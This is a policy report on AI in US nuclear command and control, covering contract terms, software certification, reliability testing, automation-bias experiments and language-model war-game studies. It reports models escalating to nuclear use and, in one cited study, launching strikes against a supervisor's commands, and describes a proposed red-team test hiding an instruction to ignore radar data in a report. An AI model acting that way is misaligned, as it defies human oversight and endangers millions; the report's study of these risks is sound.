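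Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see what military users typed into Claude or shut down a model that the Pentagon already had. Such a contractual limit depends on the customer's honesty, much like the government's own promise to keep a human in the loop. But it would have given an official who objected to a use written terms to cite, and given the company a reason to end the contract if it learned of a violation.

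Other suppliers accepted broader terms. Officials said that by late February 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the use of their models for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work, and xAI had also signed a classified deal. OpenAI then negotiated some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its own classified agreement, though those limits are open to interpretation. None of these suppliers' published terms appears to mention nuclear weapons or NC3, but the contract papers Biddle obtained are heavily redacted, so such a term could exist.

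An "all lawful purposes" contract limits nuclear uses only where the law does, and the law currently sets few limits. Section 1638 prohibits nothing, and the 2022 promise is not a law. But the clause also means that Congress could change the limits under every such contract at once. If the Senate committee's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions became law, these contracts would no longer permit that use, and no supplier would have to negotiate the change. This is a fairly good argument for the Pentagon's position that elected officials should set the limits, provided that they do so.

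### From an office summary to a nuclear briefing

A commercial model can influence nuclear work without being part of NC3. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Nothing links that office to nuclear forces, but if a STRATCOM manager adopted the same rule, a model would help shape nearly every document the staff produced.

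Suppose an analyst has a 40-page report on a Russian missile regiment. Two sources report that the regiment's mobile launchers have left their base, but a satellite image from the same morning appears to show them in their garages. The analyst asks a model for a one-paragraph summary, which mentions the departure but leaves out the image. Another officer copies the paragraph onto a slide for the commander's morning briefing. The commander then asks planners to prepare for a dispersed Russian force, and they revise an option that could later go to the president. The officer, the commander and the planners may not know that a model wrote the paragraph.

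Small error rates add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a headquarters produces 50 summaries a day and the model drops an important caveat from one in 100. It would lose a caveat every two days on average, and if readers caught 90% of these omissions, about 18 a year would still get through. Most would probably do no harm, and human staff also omit things; tired officers might do worse than the model. But different officers tend to make different mistakes, while one model may leave out the same kind of evidence in every office that uses it, so comparing two offices' reports would not reveal the omission.

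The Maven Smart System may already contribute to STRATCOM's logistics through US Transportation Command. Maven used Claude until the Pentagon switched it to other models in 2026, so a commercial language model's work could have reached STRATCOM this way.

The simplest precaution is to label text that a model wrote, in line with General Shanahan's call for disclosure. But if every document has to go through AI, all of them will soon carry the same "AI-assisted" label, and readers will learn to ignore it. It would be more useful to link each important claim to the original report and record whether a person has checked it. In the example, the officer preparing the slide could then have opened the satellite image before the briefing.

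## What must an AI tool pass before it enters nuclear command?

Software that helps arm or launch an American nuclear weapon must pass formal certification. The Air Force's published rules would make certification very hard for a machine-learning model. But those rules do not clearly apply to software that warns of an attack or helps plan a strike, where AI is more likely to be adopted.

### What nuclear surety covers

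Nuclear surety is the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. First, the military must prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. Second, it must prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without a valid order. Third, it must prevent anyone from arming or launching one by mistake. Fourth, it must prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or launch of a weapon. In these standards, "prevent" means to make an event less likely, not impossible.

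The reference to digital means is new. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and officials updated them because new weapons rely more on digital technology. The standards do not mention AI.

These rules are mainly for negative control, so they do not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. The instruction refers to a separate, classified directive for the safety of nuclear command and control. That directive might contain strict rules for warning software, or none.

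### How the Air Force certifies software

Each military department certifies its own nuclear systems. The Department of the Air Force sets out its process in *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), which it last changed in March 2026. A programme manager who wants to add or modify equipment first describes how the change could affect certification. Officials then agree on a plan that lists the necessary tests and documents.

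Several offices must each approve part of the plan. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center checks that the equipment works with the weapon, and the Air Force Safety Center checks that the design is safe. A Pentagon under secretary approves the safety rules for the whole weapon system. The first unit to use a new system must also train its people and pass an inspection.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) sets the detailed rules for software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon. The list does not include attack warning. The manual also exempts mission-planning software for aircraft, because an operator shows human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. Under this wording, an AI could plan a bomber's entire nuclear mission without this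 safety certification, provided that a person entered the result.

The strictest review applies to software that can create or alter a signal to arm or launch a weapon. An organisation managed and funded separately from the developers examines the source code for sabotage as well as mistakes. It may not tell the developers how it tests, and the developers may not hire its former staff for the same programme for at least three years. The reviewers should also compile the program themselves and compare their copy with the developers' version, bit for bit. The Air Force may field only the version it has certified.

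The manual describes human control more precisely than the phrase "in the loop" does. Software may send the final launch or release signal only after two separate human actions, neither of which an operator could perform by accident. Until then, a single action must be enough to cancel. Designers should also avoid any system that goes ahead unless someone stops it.

### Why retraining is a problem

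These rules seem designed for programs that people can understand by reading them. Under them, reviewers should be able to audit all the source code easily, including code that another program generated. But a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so the weights would presumably need review too, although reviewers could learn little by reading them.

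The manual forbids software that can modify its own instructions, which would probably rule out a model that kept learning in service. A frozen model might comply, but it would go out of date. For example, the developers of the missile-warning filter described earlier have to retrain it as new foreign weapons appear. Retraining can change a model's answers in cases unrelated to the new weapon, so reviewers could not trace the effects to a few edited lines of code and would have to test the whole model again.

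Commercial AI companies often release updates as soon as automated tests are complete. The Department of the Air Force bans this practice for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent reviewers.

AI could still be used near the weapon. The Air Force allows frequent updates to less critical software if that software can receive data from critical software but not send any back. A model could therefore read a missile's status reports and predict which part would fail next. Engineers could retrain it every month because it could not send anything to the missile.

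The manual also has a navigation rule that would make sense for attack warning. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that use different physics, such as inertial sensors and radar, each source may be exempt from independent testing, but the software that merges them would probably need the strictest review. A model that merged satellite and radar warnings would create a similar single point of failure, yet no public rule appears to require the same review.

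The Air Force is rewriting its manual of nuclear safety design criteria. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, Segura describes a three-day meeting of more than 80 experts. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to early June 2025. The Air Force expected to publish the new version that year, but the 2022 revision still appears to be the latest available. Colonel Andrew Lazar, head of the Weapons Safety Division, said it wanted to help new systems comply "without slowing you down". Segura's account does not mention AI.

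### Thirty thousand trials

If reviewers can't learn enough from a model's code, they have to rely on trials. Suppose officials require a tool to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. If its failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

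(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

By the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the tool fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Strictly speaking, they would also have to start over after each retraining, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

Some tasks can provide 30,000 trials quickly. Space Force staff were following more than 6,500 potential missile events a month in 2023, so a warning filter could process 30,000 in less than five months. But only about five events a month were real. At that rate, it would take 500 years to collect the 30,000 real events needed to show that the filter missed fewer than one real missile in 10,000.

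Testers can run simulations much faster, but 30,000 versions of the same imagined attack are not independent trials because they all share the designers' assumptions. Testers have no data from an actual nuclear attack to check those assumptions.

Exercises are more realistic but much rarer. The Air Force simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, with crews turning their keys but no missile leaving its silo. Even with a full exercise every week, reaching 30,000 trials would take nearly 577 years. No exercise can reproduce nuclear explosions that disrupt radio signals, and making a crew believe that its country is under attack would be seriously dangerous.

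### How STRATCOM estimates reliability now

STRATCOM already estimates how reliable its weapons and orders are. It set out its method in a June 2020 instruction, SI 526-01, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), explains that the military services must report each weapon's accuracy and the probability that it will detonate where planned, leaving aside enemy action. The services must test a new weapon enough to estimate these figures to a set precision, then test enough each year to detect a given decline. STRATCOM redacted the precision and confidence levels, so outsiders can't judge whether there are enough tests.

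The services also estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step in time. When feasible, a test flight begins with a practice emergency action message, so that it tests the order as well as the missile. STRATCOM separately grades the radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch facilities, rating 99% connectivity over a year as satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

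Hayes objects that STRATCOM leaves the reliability of orders out of damage expectancy, the figure planners use to decide how many weapons a target needs. For example, if a missile is 90% reliable and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and acting on an order, the chance that both work is 76.5%, but planners would use 90%. Hayes argues that such figures create false confidence and could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

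The omission is real, but multiplying the two figures to get 76.5% would introduce another error. Two missiles might fail independently, whereas one lost message could stop every missile at a base. A planner who used 76.5% might assign a second missile from the same base, which would not help if the order never arrived. Showing leaders both figures would be better. Hayes also gives no evidence that these estimates have ever influenced a president, so that part of the argument is speculative.

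A stronger objection is that peacetime tests may not show how a system would perform during an attack. Hayes cites Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued in 1987 that no single probability could usefully describe the reliability of nuclear communications during an attack. Links would fail and return as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. Crews would try to improvise, but the procedures that prevent unauthorised launches also discourage improvisation, so the military can't practise it realistically.

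An AI program that routes messages could therefore score 99% in peacetime and do much worse in a war. Hayes wants STRATCOM to measure an AI tool's false alarms and missed detections, its resistance to misleading inputs, and how quickly people can work with it. STRATCOM would also have to test communications under different levels of cyberattack. Hayes acknowledges that STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since 2020.

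### Old equipment, many offices and fewer testers

General John Hyten told Congress in March 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in his 27 months as STRATCOM's commander. But he couldn't "effectively explain" why the system was so reliable, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier using many different pathways and structures. A 2010 Pentagon contract notice, which Hayes also quotes, described NC3 as having no single operating system or coding language. An AI tool might therefore need a different connection to each system it used, and engineers would have to test each one. It would also be hard to predict how the tool might affect the system's reliability, which even Hyten could not effectively explain.

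Responsibility is just as scattered. The Department of Defense's surety instruction assigns duties to 13 officials, agencies and groups of commanders, and NNSA shares some of the work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the testing of military AI, is not among the 13. The instruction does not make clear who would test an Air Force model and a Space Force model together if each had passed its own department's tests.

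Secrecy makes testing harder too. Some of the best test data would be too secret for most of a supplier's engineers to see, so they would have to fix a model without seeing the cases it got wrong. Unclassified data can also become classified when combined. When STRATCOM released SI 526-01, it withheld some unclassified passages because together they would have revealed classified information. A model given thousands of unclassified documents could combine them in its answers and reveal classified information in the same way.

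The surety instruction bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which concerns ways to set off a weapon without authorisation, from joining a two-person team that can reach a weapon. A model trained on this information might reveal it to a member of such a team. Officials would need to restrict who could use the model as well as who could see the original documents.

The Pentagon may have fewer independent testers. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for the operational test office (DOT&E) by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported in mid-2026. The office has tested STRATCOM's planning software and reports independently on whether nuclear command systems would survive an attack. The cut, which Congress can reject, would be oddly timed, since the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons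 function against adversaries who adapt.

### A proposed test for AI in NC3

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common set of tests for AI in NC3 and the weapons laboratories. STRATCOM, NNSA, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the tests. STRATCOM and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then implement them, with the strictest oversight for uses where a failure could lead to escalation.

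Testers would measure how often a model invented information on data like those it would handle in service, not on a public benchmark. They would also watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would then attack the model, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads. A tester might hide an instruction to ignore the radar data in an intelligence report, then check whether the model followed it and whether the operator noticed.

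The proposal would help fill the gap in the public rules because it covers warning and decision support as well as weapons. But it sets no passing score and gives no one the power to reject a tool. STRATCOM would also help write and run the tests, then use the tools that passed. The Air Force prohibits this arrangement for software that can launch a weapon, and its requirement for independent reviewers would be worth copying.

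The proposal would also add DARPA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which has no member whose main job is AI. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted any of this. The AI assessments that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act might address some of the same issues, but they may miss nuclear tools with few users.

### The risk of waiting

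Refusing to approve a new tool leaves the old one in place, which can also fail. Suppose the current software fails once in 1,000 uses, and an AI replacement has completed 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. Officials can then be 95% confident that the replacement fails less than once in 2,000 uses. If they insisted on 30,000 trials, they would meanwhile keep using software that was probably at least twice as likely to fail.

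This is a good argument for comparing a new tool with the one it would replace, rather than with a perfect one. But how easily operators can spot failures matters as well as how often they happen. Operators may have learned over decades to recognise the old software's mistakes, whereas the new tool's could be rarer but harder to notice.

Ageing equipment makes delay more harmful. In 2019 Hyten expected the military to have to replace the existing command system in about a decade, or around 2029. The Department of Defense expects digital technology to make information processing more reliable but warns of new vulnerabilities. However, these are mostly reasons to buy new equipment, and the military could replace an old radio or computer without adding AI.

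Supporters of faster adoption also worry that rivals will adopt AI sooner. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memo made a similar argument for the whole Pentagon, ranking the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". The argument is most convincing for cyber defence, because an attacker with AI could change methods much faster than officials could recertify a defensive program. It is much less convincing for launch software, because American missiles would be no less able to retaliate if China or Russia adopted AI sooner. If certification is too slow, the Pentagon could also hire more testers.

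## Would people keep real control of a decision that AI informs?

A president with sole authority over nuclear weapons can still have little control over a particular decision, because software may have shaped almost everything the president knows about it. Experiments suggest that most people do not simply accept a wrong answer from a machine, and that military cadets accept one less often than civilians of the same age. But nobody appears to have published a test of officers using AI in conditions close to a nuclear crisis. Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises, with some alarming results, but these results are a poor guide to what a president would do after reading a model's advice.

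### Authority without control

Suppose a warning officer's screen shows four missiles and a confidence of 97%, and the officer has a minute to confirm or reject the warning. The program has left out a satellite image with an odd glare and a note that one radar is out of service, because neither changed its result. The officer has the authority to reject the warning, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to. This arrangement would satisfy most rules that require a human in the loop.

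The AI system has already determined what the officer sees, how certain it looks and how much time the officer has to question it. To have real control, the officer would need to be able to open the image, know how often the system has been wrong when it reported 97% confidence, and have time to call the radar site.

Shanahan warns that leaders under pressure might not have a chance to ask what part AI played in the intelligence before them. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, adds that speed could weaken oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A plan that an officer approved too quickly could still be in the president's satchel months later.

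AI will probably influence nuclear decisions first through ordinary intelligence work, the indirect route that worries Shanahan. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert came. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

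Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

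People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by 1.7 points. These effects are fairly small, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. But the results suggest that a little familiarity with chatbots would not do much to keep an official from being swayed by AI advice.

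A newer experiment tested people more like those who would use such tools. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustments for sex, age, practice scores and views of AI.

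Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people dismiss good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks shaky. The number of trials analyzed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

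The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description of its testing is accurate. But it also means that officers might be least sceptical of a tool that had passed nuclear certification, whose rare mistakes would matter most.

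Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already much better at the task during practice, getting 77% correct against the civilians' 52%.

Both experiments resemble missile warning in that people had seconds to tell friend from enemy, or real from false, with a machine's advice, but the differences are probably more important. Nobody would die if a cadet was wrong. Each participant worked alone, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several teams, who might catch a mistake or reassure one another. Neither group included STRATCOM officers or presidential advisers. Both experiments tested only wrong advice, not a machine's failure to give an alert.

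The AI in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants reason to be cautious. A real warning tool might go years without an error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often an experienced crew would accept a rare mistake by such a tool.

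### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are closer to a real warning crew's situation. In March, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

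They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated decision aid made an error and Army practice favoured the automatic settings. If crews are taught to trust the machine, a crew member who does so is following procedure, although automation bias is usually described as a fault in one person's judgement. A review of the procedures might reveal this problem, but psychological testing of individual officers would not.

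The Patriot crews had real weapons, real enemies and very little time, so the cases are better evidence of how people act under pressure than any survey. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the Patriot used conventional automation. Nuclear warning also involves more people and a second kind of sensor, and a president can often wait, whereas a Patriot crew that waits too long may die within a minute.

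In another case, trusting the machine more would have saved lives. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training officers to distrust software would therefore cause some disasters as well as prevent others.

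### Language models in war games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors published one of the first tests of language models in this field, in which several models ran invented countries through a series of crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and that in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. The work is now mainly of historical interest because the countries were fictional and the models are long out of date.

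Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The comparison is useful because most other tests have no human players. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show how often either group would use nuclear weapons.

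*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 later models by Xu and co-authors, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands and better reasoning did not prevent it. Such disobedience would be a disaster in an agent that controlled weapons, but it matters less in a tool that can only give advice.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known recent study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender.

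Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A developer who tested the model only without deadlines could have wrongly concluded that it was cautious.

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, partly because it counts games rather than decisions. The average game had almost 16 turns, or about 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move independently had only a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would still include at least one:

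1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Once a player reached the nuclear level, each action had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which always made the action more aggressive. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that two of the three all-out wars resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level. Payne also reports this and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

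Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models provides data about models and not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also think the models' escalation is unsurprising, because published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without access to that data.

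Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking eight models single questions with fixed answers and no prize for winning. They collected about 380,000 responses on four areas of nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose threats more often, with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use making up 8% to 23% of responses.

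Jensen and colleagues asked the models each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States, a difference that could partly reflect the two countries' actual doctrines. The main limitation is that no human experts answered the same questions, so readers cannot tell whether 8% or 23% is high.

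Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model chooses to launch. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which had nothing to do with strategy, raised the English rate to 93%. However, Touchent deliberately left morality out of the prompt and made launching the winning move, so a launch may show only that the model understood the game.

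GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a long game against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win before time ran out | 100% of games |
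| Touchent | Make the last move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The last column counts different things, but the results still vary very widely. Saying that a model "uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time" means little without describing the rules of the test. Companies have released newer models since these tests, and those might behave differently.

### Why a war game does not predict a president's decision

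Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that chatbots already help human strategists make decisions. So the important question is how a model's advice changes what those people do. None of these games included a human decision-maker who received such advice.

Advice can do harm only if it is bad and reaches a decision-maker who then makes a worse decision than they would have made without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool wrongly recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, the commander's staff pass on a tenth of those recommendations, and the president follows a tenth of the ones that arrive. The tool would change the president's decision in 0.2% of crises. If the staff passed on every recommendation and the president followed half, it would do so in 10%. The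 war games can at most estimate how often the tool gives bad advice, and that rate depends heavily on the prompt.

An extreme recommendation might instead make a president distrust the tool and become more cautious. A mild but slightly misleading summary could do more damage because nobody would notice anything wrong. The games provide very little evidence about such summaries, or about software that classifies missile tracks, because neither summarizing nor classifying involves choosing a move.

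A better experiment would give the same simulated crisis to many teams of serving officers and let a randomly selected half use the tool. Researchers could plant some errors in its output and then compare the teams' decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, and for tests of the complete system an organisation would use. Until someone runs such an experiment, the war games are most useful as a warning about what to test. For example, they show that developers should test a model with and without a deadline and run each prompt more than once.

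### Which safeguards would help?

An independent channel without AI does the most to restore people's control over what they see. In 1979, NORAD officers exposed a false alarm by contacting the sensor sites directly. The channel has to carry each sensor's own data, and crews have to use it routinely, because nobody will trust an unfamiliar backup in a crisis. It works less well for intelligence, where there may be no equivalent of a radar site to call. Agahi cites the February 28, 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of not verifying the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments. A planner could guard against this by requiring an analyst to confirm a target from sources the model had not processed.

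Showing a model's uncertainty can keep a result from looking more certain than it is, but only if the number is accurate. If a program labels 1,000 tracks "90% likely to be a missile", about 900 should turn out to be missiles. The Space Force could check this for ordinary launches, but it has no real nuclear attacks to check against, so a precise percentage for an attack would be misleading. Describing the uncertainty in plain words and listing the missing evidence would be more honest.

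For a language model, the display could show several of the model's answers to the same question. An officer who sees three recommendations to wait and two to threaten nuclear use would know not to rely on any of them. The officer would learn much less from answers that agree, since Gemini, the most consistent model in the benchmark's crisis scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

Another option is to train people to disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make users examine and independently verify a program's output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Practice would also help. If one in 1,000 of a tool's alerts is false and a crew sees 100 alerts a year, the crew would see a false one about once a decade, but instructors could plant one every month in training. The 1979 alarm showed that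 such drills must stay off the live system.

A commander could also assign one officer to argue against each AI assessment. This might become a ritual, with the officer raising the same objections every time and no one changing the plan. The experiments suggest that the role would work better if the officer saw the raw data before the AI's answer, since participants who had already made their own identification usually kept it.

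More time helps with almost every kind of error, but it is the hardest safeguard to provide. A president might have about seven minutes to deliberate during a Russian attack, and the check in 1979 took about six. Checks should therefore start automatically with the first alert, rather than waiting until someone becomes suspicious. If AI saves two minutes elsewhere, procedures could reserve them for checking. Otherwise staff will probably use them to add more options. In a slower crisis, commanders could refuse to use an AI assessment that nobody has had time to check.

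Finally, the Pentagon could forbid AI from recommending or ranking nuclear options. This rule would be fairly easy to understand and audit. Jensen and colleagues found a readiness to threaten, and the rule would prevent it from reaching a president directly. But it wouldn't cover the officer in the first example, whose screen made no recommendation. A program that only reports facts still selects which ones to report. The rule would also be harder to apply to AI agents. Shanahan expects it to be much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it towards a task.

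These safeguards depend on one another. An independent channel is useless without time to consult it, and people trained to question an AI's output need other information to check it against. If the Pentagon could adopt only one safeguard, the independent channel would probably be the best choice, because it can reveal an error that nobody suspected.

### People make mistakes without AI too

The main counterargument is that unaided people are not a safe alternative. The crew of the Vincennes made a fatal error even though their computer was right. With no time limit, the civilians in the aircraft experiment identified only 52% of the practice images correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

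A tool that sometimes misleads people can still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose an officer is right 77% of the time, as the cadets were in practice, and an AI 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the officer accepts the AI's answer in half of their disagreements.

| Case, per 100 identifications | How often it happens | Final errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 73.2 | 0 |
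| Only the AI is right | 21.9 | 10.9 |
| Only the officer is right | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Both are wrong | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 14 |

The officer's error rate falls from 23% to 14%, although in about 2 of every 100 cases the AI's answer leads the officer to abandon a correct one. If the officer always accepted the AI's answer, the error rate would be 5%, so someone who cared only about the total number of errors would want the officer to trust the AI more.

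This is a good argument for AI in tasks like inspecting parts or sorting routine missile tracks. It is weaker for a nuclear warning, because the 95% would come from tests on something else. Some errors are also worse than others. If the military misses a real attack for a few minutes, its submarines can still retaliate, but a president who believes a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A tool that halved mistakes overall but made false alarms more convincing would not be worth adopting.

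AI could instead be used to raise doubts. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests systems that could check or veto human escalation but never start it. A veto would conflict with positive control and with the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. If a program could only flag reasons for doubt, such as a radar being out of service, the president would be free to ignore it. It could still be wrong, and an adversary might try to trigger false doubts during a real attack. But its mistakes would usually delay a decision, whereas a program that made a false alarm look certain could remove the last reason to wait.

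## Does AI make nuclear deterrence more stable or less?

The effect depends on how AI is used. AI that improves warning of an attack could make a mistaken launch less likely, while AI that finds an opponent's missiles could give both sides a reason to fire early. No public evidence shows that AI has yet made a nuclear crisis better or worse, so most of the debate is about what it might do.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, define strategic stability narrowly as the absence of any incentive for a country to attempt a disarming first strike. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* also includes manageable crises and controlled arms races in its definition. It helps to consider separately whether AI lets either side gain by striking first and whether it pushes either side into a strike through fear or error.

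A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the conditions are connected. Suppose a president thinks an attack is coming with probability p. If the president waits and the attack comes, the country suffers a loss of 100. If the president strikes first, the opponent retaliates with whatever survives, and the loss is 90. Waiting costs nothing if no attack was coming. Striking first therefore reduces the expected loss only if:

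p × 100 > 90, so p > 90%

If AI helped the president's forces destroy more of the opponent's missiles, the loss from retaliation might fall to 40. Striking first would then look better once p passed 40%. Better warning affects the president's estimate of p instead, making it less likely to be wrongly high. Real presidents don't decide like this, and the model leaves out morality and allies, but it shows why some improvements can make deterrence more stable while others make it less stable.

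### The case for more AI

Most supporters first argue that AI could improve early warning. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI could process satellite and radar data faster and so give leaders more time. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this helps less against an opponent with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. Even Shanahan, who thinks the risks of faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits, lists better arms control monitoring among AI's possible stabilising effects.

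*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) opposes AI in command but argues for it in intelligence work, using a missed clue from 1962 to show what better analysis could do. US intelligence had one photograph of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the meantime, US military leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island.

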